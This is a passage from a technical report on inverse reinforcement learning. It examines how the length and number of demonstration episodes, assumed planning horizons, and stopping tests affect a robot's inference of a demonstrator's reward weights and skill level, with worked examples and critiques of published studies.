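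If an observer of the random walk records only the first ten actions of each run, a 20% error in b requires 64, 12, 6, 12 and 53 recordings for the five skill levels, from lowest to highest. The number for the expert at p = 0.999 is the same as with full episodes. The number for the person at p = 0.6 rises from 13 to 64, which is more than for the expert. Full low-skill episodes were more informative than the expert's only because they were five times as long.

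Cutting a recording short harms the estimate only by losing data, as long as the learner keeps the actions it saw. The likelihood is a product over actions, so it is just as valid for half an episode. Discarding long episodes, however, biases the estimate of b upward. Someone who goes the right way with probability p = 0.75 has b = 1.10 and takes 20 steps on average. An observer who discards every run of more than 20 steps loses the 36% of runs with the most mistakes. In the remaining runs, the person goes the right way 82% of the time, which corresponds to b = 1.55. Collecting more runs under the same rule won't correct the error.

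This kind of selection happens in practice. In *Visible Touch* (2026), researchers collected demonstrations for a robot with touch sensors and found that adding a review pass after collection biased the dataset towards shorter trajectories with less recovery from mistakes. They chose not to require a success label and kept any run that contained a grasp and at least five steps of movement after trimming pauses. Time limits can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues report that 13 of the 100 demonstrations of Square by the worse operators ran past 25 seconds, so a 25-second cutoff would have excluded them.

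Guo and colleagues chose 25 seconds because it is robomimic's standard limit for testing a trained robot, and they show how much such a limit can affect a comparison of demonstrators. They trained robots by behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions without inferring a reward. With a 25-second limit, the robots needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the worse operators as from the better ones to reach the same success rate. With a 100-second limit, they needed only 1.11 times as many, because many robots trained on slow demonstrations took longer than 25 seconds to succeed. On Can, which involves moving a can between bins, the ratio fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the difference there was not due to the time limit.

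Length also affects how much weight each person gets when a learner pools several people's demonstrations. In a dataset with equal numbers of demonstrations from the better and worse operators, Guo and colleagues found that the worse ones supplied 66% of the training sequences. The same imbalance arises in inverse reinforcement learning if the learner multiplies probabilities over all recorded actions and assumes that everyone shares the same reward weights and skill. Giving each demonstration equal weight made little difference in behaviour cloning. The mixed set needed 15% more demonstrations than the two groups' separate values predicted under the usual sampling, and 14% more under equal weighting.

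### How short a fragment can be

An observer who sees only part of a movement may still be able to infer its purpose. In *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018) derive a minimum length for such a fragment. Inverse optimal control is the engineering counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, usually for continuous motion. Jin and colleagues assume that the motion minimises a weighted sum of known features, so they treat skill as perfect and only the weights as unknown.

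If a motion is optimal, no tiny change to any control input can lower its cost. Each observed moment therefore gives one equation per input. The equations contain r unknown feature weights and n further unknowns, one for each dimension of the state, which summarise how the motion continues after the recording stops. Jin and colleagues collect the equations in what they call a recovery matrix. The learner can determine the weights, up to a common scale, once the matrix contains r + n − 1 independent equations. With m control inputs, that requires at least

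(r + n − 1) / m moments, rounded up.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The arm has four state dimensions, two inputs and two relevant features, so the minimum is (2 + 4 − 1)/2 = 2.5 moments, which rounds up to three. At three increasing levels of simulated sensor noise, the algorithm needed an average of 65, 101 and 289 of the 2,000 moments in the full motion. It kept observing until one set of weights fitted clearly better than the alternatives, so extra noise lengthened the recording but didn't make the weights less accurate. Their relative error stayed below 0.2%. Adding four irrelevant features at the middle noise level raised the average from 101 moments to 414 and the error to 0.32%.

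So a perfect demonstrator can reveal their preferences in a seventh of a movement or less. In the earlier example, a thousand identical detours by a perfect expert left the penalty for a restricted zone almost unconstrained, because the driver had only two routes and the better one stayed better over a wide range of penalties. The arm, however, can adjust its force by any amount. Each moment is like an exact tie between slightly more force and slightly less, so the best motion shifts slightly whenever the weights change.

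The result depends heavily on perfectly optimal demonstrations and a known model of the arm's physics. The noise in the experiment came from the sensors, whereas a person's mistakes would violate the equations themselves.

Which part of a motion is recorded can matter as much as how long the recording is. In a simpler simulated system with 100 time steps, most of the useful movement came in the first ten. Older methods, which ignored what happens after the recording stops, needed 25 steps when the recording began at step 1 and 60 when it began at step 3. Jin and colleagues' method needed about 20 from any of the starting points they tried. But a system resting at equilibrium gives no information about its cost function, however long the recording.

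### How far ahead the learner assumes the person looks

The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the learner assumes the demonstrator was looking, regardless of how long the recording is. The discount factor γ usually controls it. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to about 100 steps away matter substantially, while with γ = 0.9 only those up to about 10 steps away do.

In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) show that assuming a shorter horizon than the demonstrator used can work better than assuming the true one. If the learner assumes a long horizon, many different distant rewards can explain the same few actions, and these explanations can disagree about states the learner hasn't seen. A shorter horizon reduces this overfitting, but it also makes the learner ignore distant rewards the demonstrator was pursuing.

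Their theorem puts a limit on the policy regret in the worst state, measured with the true reward and the true discount γ₀. If the learner assumes γ̂, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ [2R / (1 − γ̂)²] × √[log(|S| × |Π| / δ) / (2N)] + R × (γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)].

R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, N is the number of observed state–action pairs, and |Π| is the number of different policies that could be optimal at the assumed horizon. (The paper states the theorem with 2δ, but its proof gives δ, which hardly changes the result.) The left-hand term is the loss from overfitting, which grows with γ̂ and shrinks with more data. The right-hand term is the loss from assuming too short a horizon, which vanishes when γ̂ = γ₀.

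Xu and colleagues argue that |Π| grows from a single policy at γ̂ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ̂ approaches 1. The starting point is questionable because it holds only if all the candidate rewards favour the same immediate action in each state. If they can favour different actions, every policy is already optimal for some reward at γ̂ = 0. The trade-off remains either way, because the factor 1/(1 − γ̂)² makes overfitting more harmful as γ̂ increases.

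The theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size. With 100 states, R = 1, γ₀ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and |Π| = 1 (the value that makes the bound tightest), the maximum possible regret is 100. Given 100 observed pairs, the bound on regret is lowest at γ̂ = 0.22, where it is 99.4. With 10,000 pairs, the best γ̂ rises to 0.92, but the bound falls only to 93.6.

A hundred actions from one long episode can cover much less of the task than a hundred from ten episodes with different starting points, even though N, the number of actions, is the same. Consecutive steps of an episode are in neighbouring states, and a person who walks back and forth may visit few states. The proof instead assumes that the pairs are drawn independently from all the states.

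The experiments give more direct support. Xu and colleagues used four simulated tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two were grids with rewards at a few goals, and in the other two the reward depended on nearby objects. For each task they generated ten environments and ran two standard algorithms with different amounts of data from an optimal, deterministic expert. They counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert.

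To choose γ̂, they held back a fifth of the data and picked the value that best predicted the expert's actions there. All the candidates were below 0.99, so the chosen value had to be too. The more informative result is that 0.99 itself produced more wrong actions. Choosing γ̂ with the held-back data also led to nearly the same error as choosing it with access to the expert's action in every state.

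The best γ̂ was high when data were extremely scarce, fell sharply as the amount of data grew, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with almost no data, a long horizon is worth the risk of overfitting because it lets the learner generalise from what it has seen to neighbouring states. The rule "use a short horizon when data are few" is therefore too simple, even for these four tasks.

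A learner can match an expert's actions without recovering the expert's reward weights. If an expert walks ten steps to a distant goal, a learner that assumes the expert doesn't plan ahead has to explain each step by something attractive about the next tile. The rewards it infers may then fail to predict the expert's actions when the goal moves.

Assuming too short a horizon can also distort estimates of skill, though these experiments did not test this because the expert was always perfect. On the small floor, the indifferent driver goes right because that way leads to the road, but neither first move earns an immediate reward. If the learner assumes that the driver looks only one step ahead, it must treat the two moves as tied and predict an even split at every level of skill. Even a hundred right turns in a row would then not change its estimate of b.

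## How many episodes are needed, and how to tell when there are enough

Extra episodes average out the luck in a person's mistakes and show the person acting in states the learner hasn't seen yet. Both effects matter when the demonstrator is clumsy, but a perfect demonstrator makes no mistakes, so extra episodes help only if they show new states.

### What a repeated episode adds

Fisher information adds up over independent episodes, so the best attainable standard error after N of them is

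standard error = 1 / √(N × information per episode).

In the walk to a goal ten steps away, a person who goes the right way 90% of the time supplies 5.4 units of relative information per episode. At best, five episodes give their b to within about 19%, 20 episodes to within 10% and 80 episodes to within 5%. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues report results after 5, 10, 15 and 20 episodes, and by this rule, the error should halve between 5 and 20.

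The episodes have to be independent. Ten runs by someone having a bad day are not ten separate measurements of their usual skill.

Policy regret can fall much faster than the error in the weights. For the person who goes around a restricted zone 70% of the time, the learner estimates b × (w − 4), which measures how much worse the zone is than the detour. The true value is 0.85, and after 25 trips the standard error is 0.44, about half of that. But a robot that has to pick one route only needs to know which is better, and the chance that the person takes the worse route on most of the 25 trips is below 2%. After 100 trips the standard error has halved, while the chance that the person takes the worse route on half or more of the trips is about 2 in 100,000.

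Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' learner picks from a fixed list of candidate preference weights and skill levels. Each episode multiplies the odds between candidates, so if the true combination is on the list and the data can distinguish it from the others, the chance of settling on a wrong candidate eventually shrinks exponentially with the number of episodes. However, the spacing between candidates limits how precise the estimate can be, no matter how many episodes there are.

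Suppose a perfect demonstrator has a single best route and always starts from the same tile of a floor where every command works. If the learner knows that the demonstrator is perfect, every episode after the first adds no information, just like the expert's repeated detours. To learn more, the learner has to see the demonstrator somewhere else.

### Seeing every state that matters

If a person always takes the same action in the same state, repeat visits to a state add no information about their behaviour there. The number of episodes needed is then the number it takes to see every state the person ever visits. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a bound on that number.

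Call a state relevant if the demonstrator has some chance of visiting it, let |S| be the number of relevant states, and let p be the chance that an episode visits the one it is least likely to visit. One episode misses any given relevant state with probability at most 1 − p, so N independent episodes all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Adding this up over all the relevant states gives

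P(some relevant state is never seen) ≤ |S| × (1 − p)^N.

To keep this below a chosen level δ, the learner needs N ≥ log(|S|/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)). With 50 relevant states, p = 0.05 and δ = 5%, that is log(1000)/0.0513, or 135 episodes.

| Relevant states | p | Permitted chance of missing one | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% | 135 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1% | 167 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 5% | 180 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 5% | 688 |

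Ten times as many states require only a third more episodes, because |S| appears inside a logarithm, but making the rarest state five times rarer requires five times as many. The bound overestimates the number needed when only a few states are rare. For example, if 49 of the 50 states appear in every episode and one appears in 5% of them, 59 episodes are enough. For the perfect demonstrator who always drives the same route, p is 1 and one episode covers every state they visit.

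Episode length affects N through p. Lazzati and Metelli assume that each episode lasts a fixed number of steps H, at least as large as the number of states in the task. This guarantees that p isn't zero, because cutting the loops out of any path to a state leaves a path that visits no state twice and so fits within H steps. A larger H gives each episode more time to reach rare states, which raises p and lowers N. But the episodes are also longer, and the total number of recorded actions, N × H, grows in proportion to H/p.

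Suppose 50-step episodes give p = 0.05, so the 135 episodes contain 6,750 actions. If doubling the length to 100 steps raises p to 0.08, the learner needs only 83 episodes but 8,300 actions. If it raises p to 0.12, the learner needs 55 episodes and 5,500 actions. Longer episodes therefore save actions only when p grows at least as fast as H. Someone who spends most of the session putting the robot back at the start might prefer longer episodes in both cases, because they require fewer resets. This choice exists only when the observer sets the length, and not when each run ends at the goal, since waiting longer then adds nothing.

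With full coverage, Lazzati and Metelli's learner can compute its result exactly, but that result doesn't fully determine what the person wants. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so the learner computes the average, or *centroid*, of a bounded set of them. For a perfect expert, this average assigns 1 to the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 to every other action. A robot that maximises it on the same floor, from the same start, also does as well as possible by the expert's true reward. But the average amounts to a reward for copying the expert. It doesn't separate a dislike of restricted tiles from a liking for roads, which is one of the errors that no number of episodes removes.

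When the expert is noisy, one visit per state is no longer enough, because the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action. Lazzati and Metelli's bounds for this case contain an extra factor of 1/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed in any entry of the estimated reward. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many episodes, in line with the square-root rule.

### What the theory counts as a sample

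Several other papers prove how much data inverse reinforcement learning needs, with results ranging from a few hundred samples to over a billion. Much of this variation comes from different definitions of a sample. In the results below, n is the number of states in the task and k is the number of actions.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner the expert's optimal action in every state. What the learner lacks is the rules of the floor, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next state. A sample is one observed transition, and the learner uses these to estimate the rules. It then looks for a reward that makes the given policy optimal under the true rules. With high probability it succeeds after a number of samples of order

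n² × log(nk) / g².

Here g is the margin by which the expert's action beats the alternatives under the most favourable reward. Komanduru and Honorio write it as β, but it is unrelated to rationality. If g is zero, the slightest error in the estimated rules can make the problem unsolvable, and no finite number of samples is guaranteed to be enough.

Two years later, the same pair proved a lower bound on the data needed. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) construct a family of problems that look alike but need different rewards. Any method that sees fewer than about n log n steps of a trajectory, where n is the number of states, fails on this family at least half the time. This is a mild requirement, since their exact expression gives 47 steps for 100 states.

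The two results are very far apart. In a test problem with seven states, seven actions, a discount of 0.1 and a margin of about 0.0032, the 2019 theorem requires about 1.4 billion transitions to guarantee success with 95% confidence, even if every state is equally easy to reach. The version of the 2021 bound that includes the margin rules out success with fewer than about 370. Komanduru and Honorio ran five methods on this problem. All five succeeded less than half the time when the number of transitions was near or below the lower bound, and they improved only well above it. Even the growth rates are hard to compare, because the n log n lower bound comes from problems whose margin shrinks as n grows. If the margin shrinks the same way in the upper bound, its n² growth becomes at least n⁵.

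Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a harder goal, which is to recover every reward that would make the expert optimal. Their sample is a query. The learner names any state and action it likes, and receives both the next state and the action the expert would take there. For a task with H steps, any method needs a number of queries of order at least

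(H³ × n × k / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + n),

and Metelli and colleagues show that simply querying everything equally often comes close to this. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the requirement by eight.

To measure how far an estimate of the expert's behaviour is from the truth, they look only at whether the expert ever takes an action in a given state, and ignore how often. That is right for an optimal expert, who takes an action only if it is one of the best. But for a person who makes mistakes, the frequencies are the evidence about b, and this measure leaves them out.

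*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) comes closest to answering how many episodes are needed, because it counts whole episodes. In one setting, the learner works from recordings already collected. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the size of the task and in a coefficient that compares the states in the recordings with the states visited by the policy under evaluation. The learner needs more episodes when the recordings seldom reach states that this policy visits often. It also errs on the side of rewards that are too low, which stops a robot from heading for places that look good only because the recordings contain so little about them.

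| Result | One sample is | The learner estimates | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazzati and Metelli, perfect expert | an episode | the average compatible reward | at most log(\|S\|/δ)/p |
| Komanduru and Honorio, upper bound | an observed transition | one reward that fits a known policy | order n² log(nk) for a fixed margin |
| Komanduru and Honorio, lower bound | a step of a trajectory | the same | at least order n log n |
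| Metelli and colleagues | a query of a chosen state and action | all compatible rewards | at least order H³nk(log(1/δ) + n)/ε² |
| Zhao and colleagues | an episode | all compatible rewards | polynomial in task size and coverage |

None of these results establishes how many episodes a robot needs on the floor with roads and restricted zones. Every row of the table assumes an optimal expert, and Komanduru and Honorio also assume that the learner is given the optimal policy. In the middle three rows, much of the data is used to learn how the world works, which the robot already knows. If it also knew the optimal policy, Komanduru and Honorio's problem would require no samples. Lazzati and Metelli allow for noisy experts, but they rescale their rewards afterwards, which removes the temperature from the answer. A bound for joint inference would have to limit the error in the weights and in b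 together, and it would depend on b because the information in each action depends on b.

### A test for stopping

A learner can avoid the need for a general bound by checking its own uncertainty as it goes. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a test that lets a robot decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. It works on policy regret, scaled so that 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than acting at random:

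normalised regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random).

All three values depend on the demonstrator's true reward, which the robot doesn't know, so the test uses a range of plausible rewards instead.

1. The robot receives a demonstration and updates its belief over reward weights with the Boltzmann choice rule. The designer sets b in advance.
2. It draws a large sample of weight vectors from this belief, and plans its own behaviour for the most probable one.
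3. For each sampled vector, it calculates what its normalised regret would be if those were the person's true weights.
4. It sorts these regrets and reads off a value that about 95% of them fall below. To allow for chance in the sampling it goes slightly further up the list, so with 1,000 samples it takes the 961st value instead of the 950th.
5. If that value is below a threshold, such as 0.3, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

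The small floor with four routes is simple enough to calculate by hand, this time with b unknown. After the driver has gone right and then taken the road, the learner puts the probability at 75% that the driver is indifferent to restricted tiles and 25% that the driver is cautious. Indifference is more likely, so the robot plans to take the same route. If the driver is indifferent, the regret is zero. If the driver is cautious, the robot loses 1 point, while random driving would lose 1.75 on average, so the normalised regret is 1/1.75 = 0.57. A 95% guarantee allows at most a 5% chance that regret exceeds the threshold of 0.3. Here the chance is 25%, so the robot asks for another demonstration.

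If the second episode takes the same route, the belief that the driver is cautious falls to 11%, and after a third it falls to 4.7%. The robot is now more than 95% confident of zero regret, so it stops. For 99% confidence it would need five such episodes. Repeats count as evidence here because the learner allows that the first trip may have been a mistake.

When the robot stops, it still assigns an 18% probability to the driver having low skill. The test doesn't require the robot to resolve this uncertainty, because indifferent drivers want the same route whether their skill is high or low. A good estimate of skill requires a second condition, such as a limit on the width of the interval for b.

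Fixing b in advance, as Trinh and colleagues do, changes when the robot stops. A learner that assumed high skill would stop after two of these episodes, and one that assumed low skill would need eight. Suppose the driver is really cautious and clumsy. There is a 7.6% chance that their first two trips both take this route by mistake, and the learner that assumed high skill would then stop with the wrong conclusion. The joint learner needs three such trips in a row, which has a 2.1% chance of happening. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating the demonstrator's reliability in a calibration stage before collecting any demonstrations.

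### How well the test works

Trinh and colleagues first checked whether the bound on regret holds. In grids of 25 tiles with four features, the bound was above the true regret in almost every environment and came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. But each demonstration in the grid and driving tasks was much smaller than an episode: it was one optimal action from one randomly chosen state. In the other two tasks, landing a spacecraft and guiding a robot around lava, each demonstration was a whole trajectory.

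They then compared the test with two simpler rules. Under one, the robot stops when its planned behaviour hasn't changed for several demonstrations in a row. Under the other, some demonstrations are set aside, and the robot stops when its plan matches all of them. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 if the robot always stops when its regret is acceptable and never stops when it isn't.

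In the grid and driving tasks, the regret test scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. Waiting for the plan to settle took a median of 12% fewer demonstrations than the regret test but was much less accurate. A run of similar demonstrations can leave a plan unchanged, so stability is poor evidence that the plan is good. Matching held-out demonstrations was about as accurate as the regret test, with no significant difference, but the regret test needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. In the two continuous tasks, the regret test needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

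Even when the test reduces the number of demonstrations, it can still require many. A variant that checks whether the robot has improved enough on an existing policy needed actions from 67% of all the states in the grid and driving tasks, and about six trajectories in the continuous tasks. Trinh and colleagues report that the main test needed similar amounts.

They also calculated how many demonstrations older guarantees would require for the same grids. A bound by Abbeel and Ng requires 64,963 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1,624,056 at 0.1. Making the threshold five times stricter multiplies the number by 25, as the square-root rule predicts. The older bounds have to hold for the least favourable reward, whereas the regret test relies on the robot's current beliefs, so it can stop much sooner, but a wrong assumption about b can make its result wrong.

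With enough mistakes in the demonstrations, the robot misjudges when to stop. When Trinh and colleagues replaced some of the optimal demonstrations with suboptimal ones, accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were suboptimal. False positives, where the robot stops although its regret is still too high, are the more dangerous error, and they passed 5% when about 20% of demonstrations were suboptimal. The robot should have asked for more demonstrations as the proportion of suboptimal ones rose, but the number it asked for showed no clear trend.

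Eleven people then taught a simulated robot one action at a time, without knowing which stopping rule it was using. Afterwards they rated how well the robot's behaviour matched what they wanted, from 1 to 5. The regret test used a threshold of 0.3.

| | Regret test | Plan has settled | Matches held-out actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
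| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. About 14% of the participants' actions in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, which is within the range tolerated in the simulations. The driving figure is odd because the participants had written the reward for that task themselves.

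### Choosing where to demonstrate

In the user study, the regret test needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in simulation. The simulated teacher picked states at random, and Trinh and colleagues suggest that people picked more informative ones. Informativeness also mattered in another small experiment, where the robot requested more demonstrations when the researchers supplied only ambiguous ones than when they supplied only informative ones. The ambiguous demonstrations were correct but fitted many possible goals or repeated what the robot had already seen.

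Choosing episodes deliberately, rather than at random, can reduce the number needed for coverage. Suppose the robot can start from 20 tiles, each of which leads through some state that no other start reaches. If every episode starts from a random tile, the coverage bound calls for 117 episodes to see all of these states with 95% confidence. If somebody works through the tiles in order, 20 episodes are enough. Some choices also separate hypotheses much better than others. For example, the perfect expert's four trips on well-chosen floors separated hypotheses about the penalty for the restricted zone.

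The robot can also choose which states to ask about, so the teacher doesn't need to know how it learns. In Trinh and colleagues' version, the robot calculates how much value it might lose from each state, using the same 95% bound as in the stopping test. It then asks what the person would do in the state with the greatest possible loss. In the grid and driving tasks, this reduced the proportion of states it needed by an average of 12.95% compared with random selection, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 13.24% for the variant that measures improvement over an existing policy.

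This saving is far smaller than the one in the example with 20 starting tiles, probably because the robot in these experiments was estimating only a few feature weights. What it learned about one restricted tile applied to all the others, so it could learn a good deal from randomly chosen states and didn't need to see every one. Choosing states carefully should save more when an important feature appears in only a few places.

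Choosing the starting state doesn't bias the estimates, because the choice rule gives the probability of an action in a given state, which doesn't depend on who picked the state. But choosing which finished episodes to keep does bias the estimates, as the effect of discarding long runs showed.

A state that is useful for learning preferences may be a poor place to measure skill. The robot asks about states where it could lose a lot of value, meaning those where the rewards it considers plausible favor different actions. Skill is easiest to measure where the action values are already known and differ by about 2.4 times the person's temperature. A learner could learn about both by asking about preferences first, then using what it has learned to select choices that test skill.

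## Experiments that infer preferences and skill together

The stopping test in the previous section fixed the person's skill in advance, so the robot had to learn only their preferences. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić treated both skill and preferences as unknown and measured how the estimates changed with more episodes. They suggest that experts' short episodes lead to worse estimates, which can be checked against their correlations between accuracy and episode length. The correlations support the suggestion on one of three measures, and a flaw in that measure could produce the result by itself. The worked examples below and the criticisms of the study's measures are this report's own.

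### Two ways to search for an explanation

The simulated demonstrators drove on five grid floors, with a reward built from five features. They had six different temperatures, including 5 and 10.

*Incremental Estimation of Users' Expertise Level* (Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier method that estimated only skill. It used a single number for a user's expertise, based on how far the user's actions were from optimal. This works only if the user's goal is already known. For example, a robot that assumes everyone prefers the road would rate a driver who deliberately leaves it as incompetent.

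The first of the two joint methods applies the update used for the cautious and indifferent drivers to a longer list of candidates, each pairing one set of reward weights with one temperature.

Such a list grows quickly, and the learner has to solve a planning problem for each entry. If each of five weights can take three values, there are 3⁵ = 243 sets of weights, and six temperatures bring the total to 1,458 pairs. With five values per weight, the total is 18,750.

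The second method searches the whole range of weights and temperatures, rather than a list, for the combination that best explains the record, so its answer can fall between the values a list would contain. It uses a sampling-based optimiser, a program that tries candidate combinations and scores how well each one fits. Any search of this kind needs a limit on the size of the weights, because larger weights and a lower b can cancel out. Without a limit, a whole line of combinations would fit equally well, and the reported temperature would depend on where the optimiser happened to stop.

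### How quickly the estimates improved

The discrete method, which uses the list, reached an acceptable answer at different times for different quantities.

| Episodes seen | What the discrete method had achieved |
|---|---|
| About 5 | It had found the demonstrator's broad skill group |
| About 10 | Regret was close to zero |
| About 15 | The reward weights were good |
| 20 | It still confused temperatures 5 and 10 |
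| Up to 40 | It was still getting better at separating 5 from 10 |

A person's broad skill group is easy to identify because people in different groups behave very differently. Suppose two actions differ in value by 1 and the learner is given this difference. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 that a person has a temperature of 0.5 rather than 5 then takes about 12 actions on average. Distinguishing 5 from 10 at the same odds takes about 2,400. The real learner's task is harder because it must also infer the values, but the gap between the two cases is large enough to remain.

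The choice model also predicts the slow progress between 20 and 40 episodes. The logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of independent episodes, so doubling the data typically squares the odds. If 20 episodes leave the learner at 3 to 1 in favour of the right temperature, 40 should take it to about 9 to 1. An observer who stopped at 20 might conclude that the two temperatures could not be told apart, when the learner only needed more data.

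Regret fell before the weights were accurate, as in the detour example. In these simulations, 10 episodes would have been enough to get a robot that drives well. Wanting to reuse the weights on a different floor would be a reason to collect 15, and finding the exact temperature of a very clumsy driver would take more. These counts come from five small grids and five features, so they are a poor guide to how many episodes a household robot would need.

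With 20 or more episodes, the optimiser matched or beat the discrete method. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues therefore show that a learner with enough data doesn't need a short list of candidates. With less data, a list helps because it rules out most wrong answers before the first demonstration and caps the estimate of b. An optimiser given only perfect runs will raise b to whatever limit the designer has set.

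### What happens when one unknown is wrongly fixed

Ghosal and colleagues observe that researchers have typically assumed a constant skill level, regardless of the type or quality of human feedback. To test the effect of this assumption, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also ran the learner with skill fixed at a wrong value. Its regret was about 100 times as large as when it inferred preferences and skill together.

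Assuming the wrong skill level can lead to the wrong route. Suppose a driver on the floor with four routes is cautious but quite clumsy, with b = 0.41 (τ = 2.5). On average this driver enters 0.65 restricted tiles per trip, mostly by mistake. The learner considers only the cautious weights (1, −2) and the indifferent weights (1, 0), and it assumes high skill, with b = 2.08.

Under that assumption, each trip adds 2.27 to the log odds that the driver is cautious, and each restricted tile the driver enters subtracts 4.16. The average change per trip is 2.27 − 0.65 × 4.16, or about −0.45. After 20 trips, the learner will typically put the odds at several thousand to one that the driver doesn't mind restricted tiles. The robot then drives through a restricted tile on every trip and loses 1 point each time by the driver's true reward. If the learner could also consider b = 0.41, it would eventually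 settle on the cautious weights, and the robot would then lose nothing.

The wrong skill level causes this damage only because the learner can't shrink the weights. If it could, it would infer (0.19, −0.39), which with b = 2.08 gives exactly the driver's real choice probabilities. The best route for those weights is the same as for (1, −2), so policy regret would be zero. A wrong b therefore matters most when a list or some other limit fixes the size of the weights.

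Even then, the hundredfold increase in regret is hard to translate into bad driving. Joint inference had brought regret close to zero, and a hundredfold increase from 0.001 is only 0.1. The study also defines regret by comparing soft values, which depend on the size of the weights. In the example, the soft value at the start is 2.06 for the true weights and b, and 0.40 for the shrunken weights and the assumed b. If the comparison uses each pair's own temperature, it shows a large error even though the robot would drive perfectly. The simulations are still good evidence that a wrong skill level causes harm.

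Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also tested the reverse arrangement, modelled on the 2019 method, in which the learner takes the preferences as given and estimates only skill. Wrong preferences distort the skill estimate and can even make the learner rank two drivers in the wrong order. Suppose both drivers are cautious, but the learner wrongly assumes they are indifferent. It then expects a good driver to take the route through the restricted tile to the road. The more skilled driver (b = 2.08) takes that route on 11% of trips, less often than random driving would (25%), while the less skilled driver (b = 0.69) takes it on 28%.

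After many trips, the learner estimates b = 0, the lowest possible value, for the skilled driver and b = 0.13 for the clumsy one. It therefore ranks the clumsy driver higher, and further trips will only increase its confidence in that ranking.

### Why the correlations with data are so small

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues summarised the effects of the number and length of episodes with correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. A positive correlation for weight similarity, or a negative one for either of the other two measures, means that accuracy improves as the number or length of episodes increases.

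| Measure | Correlation with number of episodes | Correlation with episode length |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the inferred weights to the true ones | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Absolute error in temperature | −0.22 | 0.31 |
| Regret, as the study defines it | −0.36 | −0.13 |

More episodes were associated with better estimates on every measure, as expected, but the correlations look weak given how much the number of episodes should matter in theory. The squared correlations, which give the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, are 3%, 5% and 13%.

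Pooling very different demonstrators can produce a weak correlation between episodes and error even when the effect is strong for each person. Suppose half the demonstrators have a typical temperature error of 0.1 after five episodes, the other half have an error of 1, and everyone's error halves by 20 episodes, as the square-root rule predicts. Measured at 5, 10, 15 and 20 episodes, the correlation is −0.96 for any one person but −0.29 for the whole group, because most of the variation in the group's errors comes from differences between demonstrators.

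The real simulations mixed six temperatures and five floors, so even with a value of −0.22, extra episodes could still help a lot to infer each demonstrator's skill.

Weight similarity is also limited because it can't go above 1. If the error in each of the five weights is a fifth of the length of the true weight vector, the cosine is already about 0.93. Halving all five errors takes four times as many episodes but raises the cosine only to about 0.98. Regret has a similar limitation because it can't go below zero, so a learner that gets close to zero by 10 episodes can't show much improvement between 10 and 20.

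### Do experts' short runs make the estimates worse?

If experts' short runs do make the estimates worse, longer episodes should go with higher weight similarity, smaller temperature error and lower regret. In the table above, they went with slightly lower weight similarity and clearly larger temperature error. Regret was lower, as expected, but its correlation with episode length was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in regret.

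However, the two results that go the other way don't refute the suggestion. Episode length depended on how well the simulated person drove and was not set by the researchers. Long episodes therefore came disproportionately from people with high temperatures, so any effect of skill on accuracy looks like an effect of length.

The correlation of 0.31 between length and temperature error could arise entirely in this way. If temperature had a correlation of 0.56 with both length and the size of the error, length and error would have a correlation of 0.31 even if length had no effect on error. Both figures are plausible, because clumsy drivers take longer and their high temperatures leave room for large estimation errors.

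The results for the walk to a goal ten steps away depend greatly on the scale used to measure the error. The next table gives the correlation between the five walkers' expected episode length and the lowest attainable error after ten episodes.

| How the error in skill is measured | Correlation with episode length |
|---|---|
| Error in temperature τ | 0.99 |
| Error in b | −0.49 |
| Error as a percentage of b | −0.18 |

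The walkers, episodes and recorded actions are identical in every row, but long episodes appear bad for estimating skill when error is measured in temperature and good when it is measured in b. The study's 0.31 therefore reflects the temperature scale more than the value of a longer recording.

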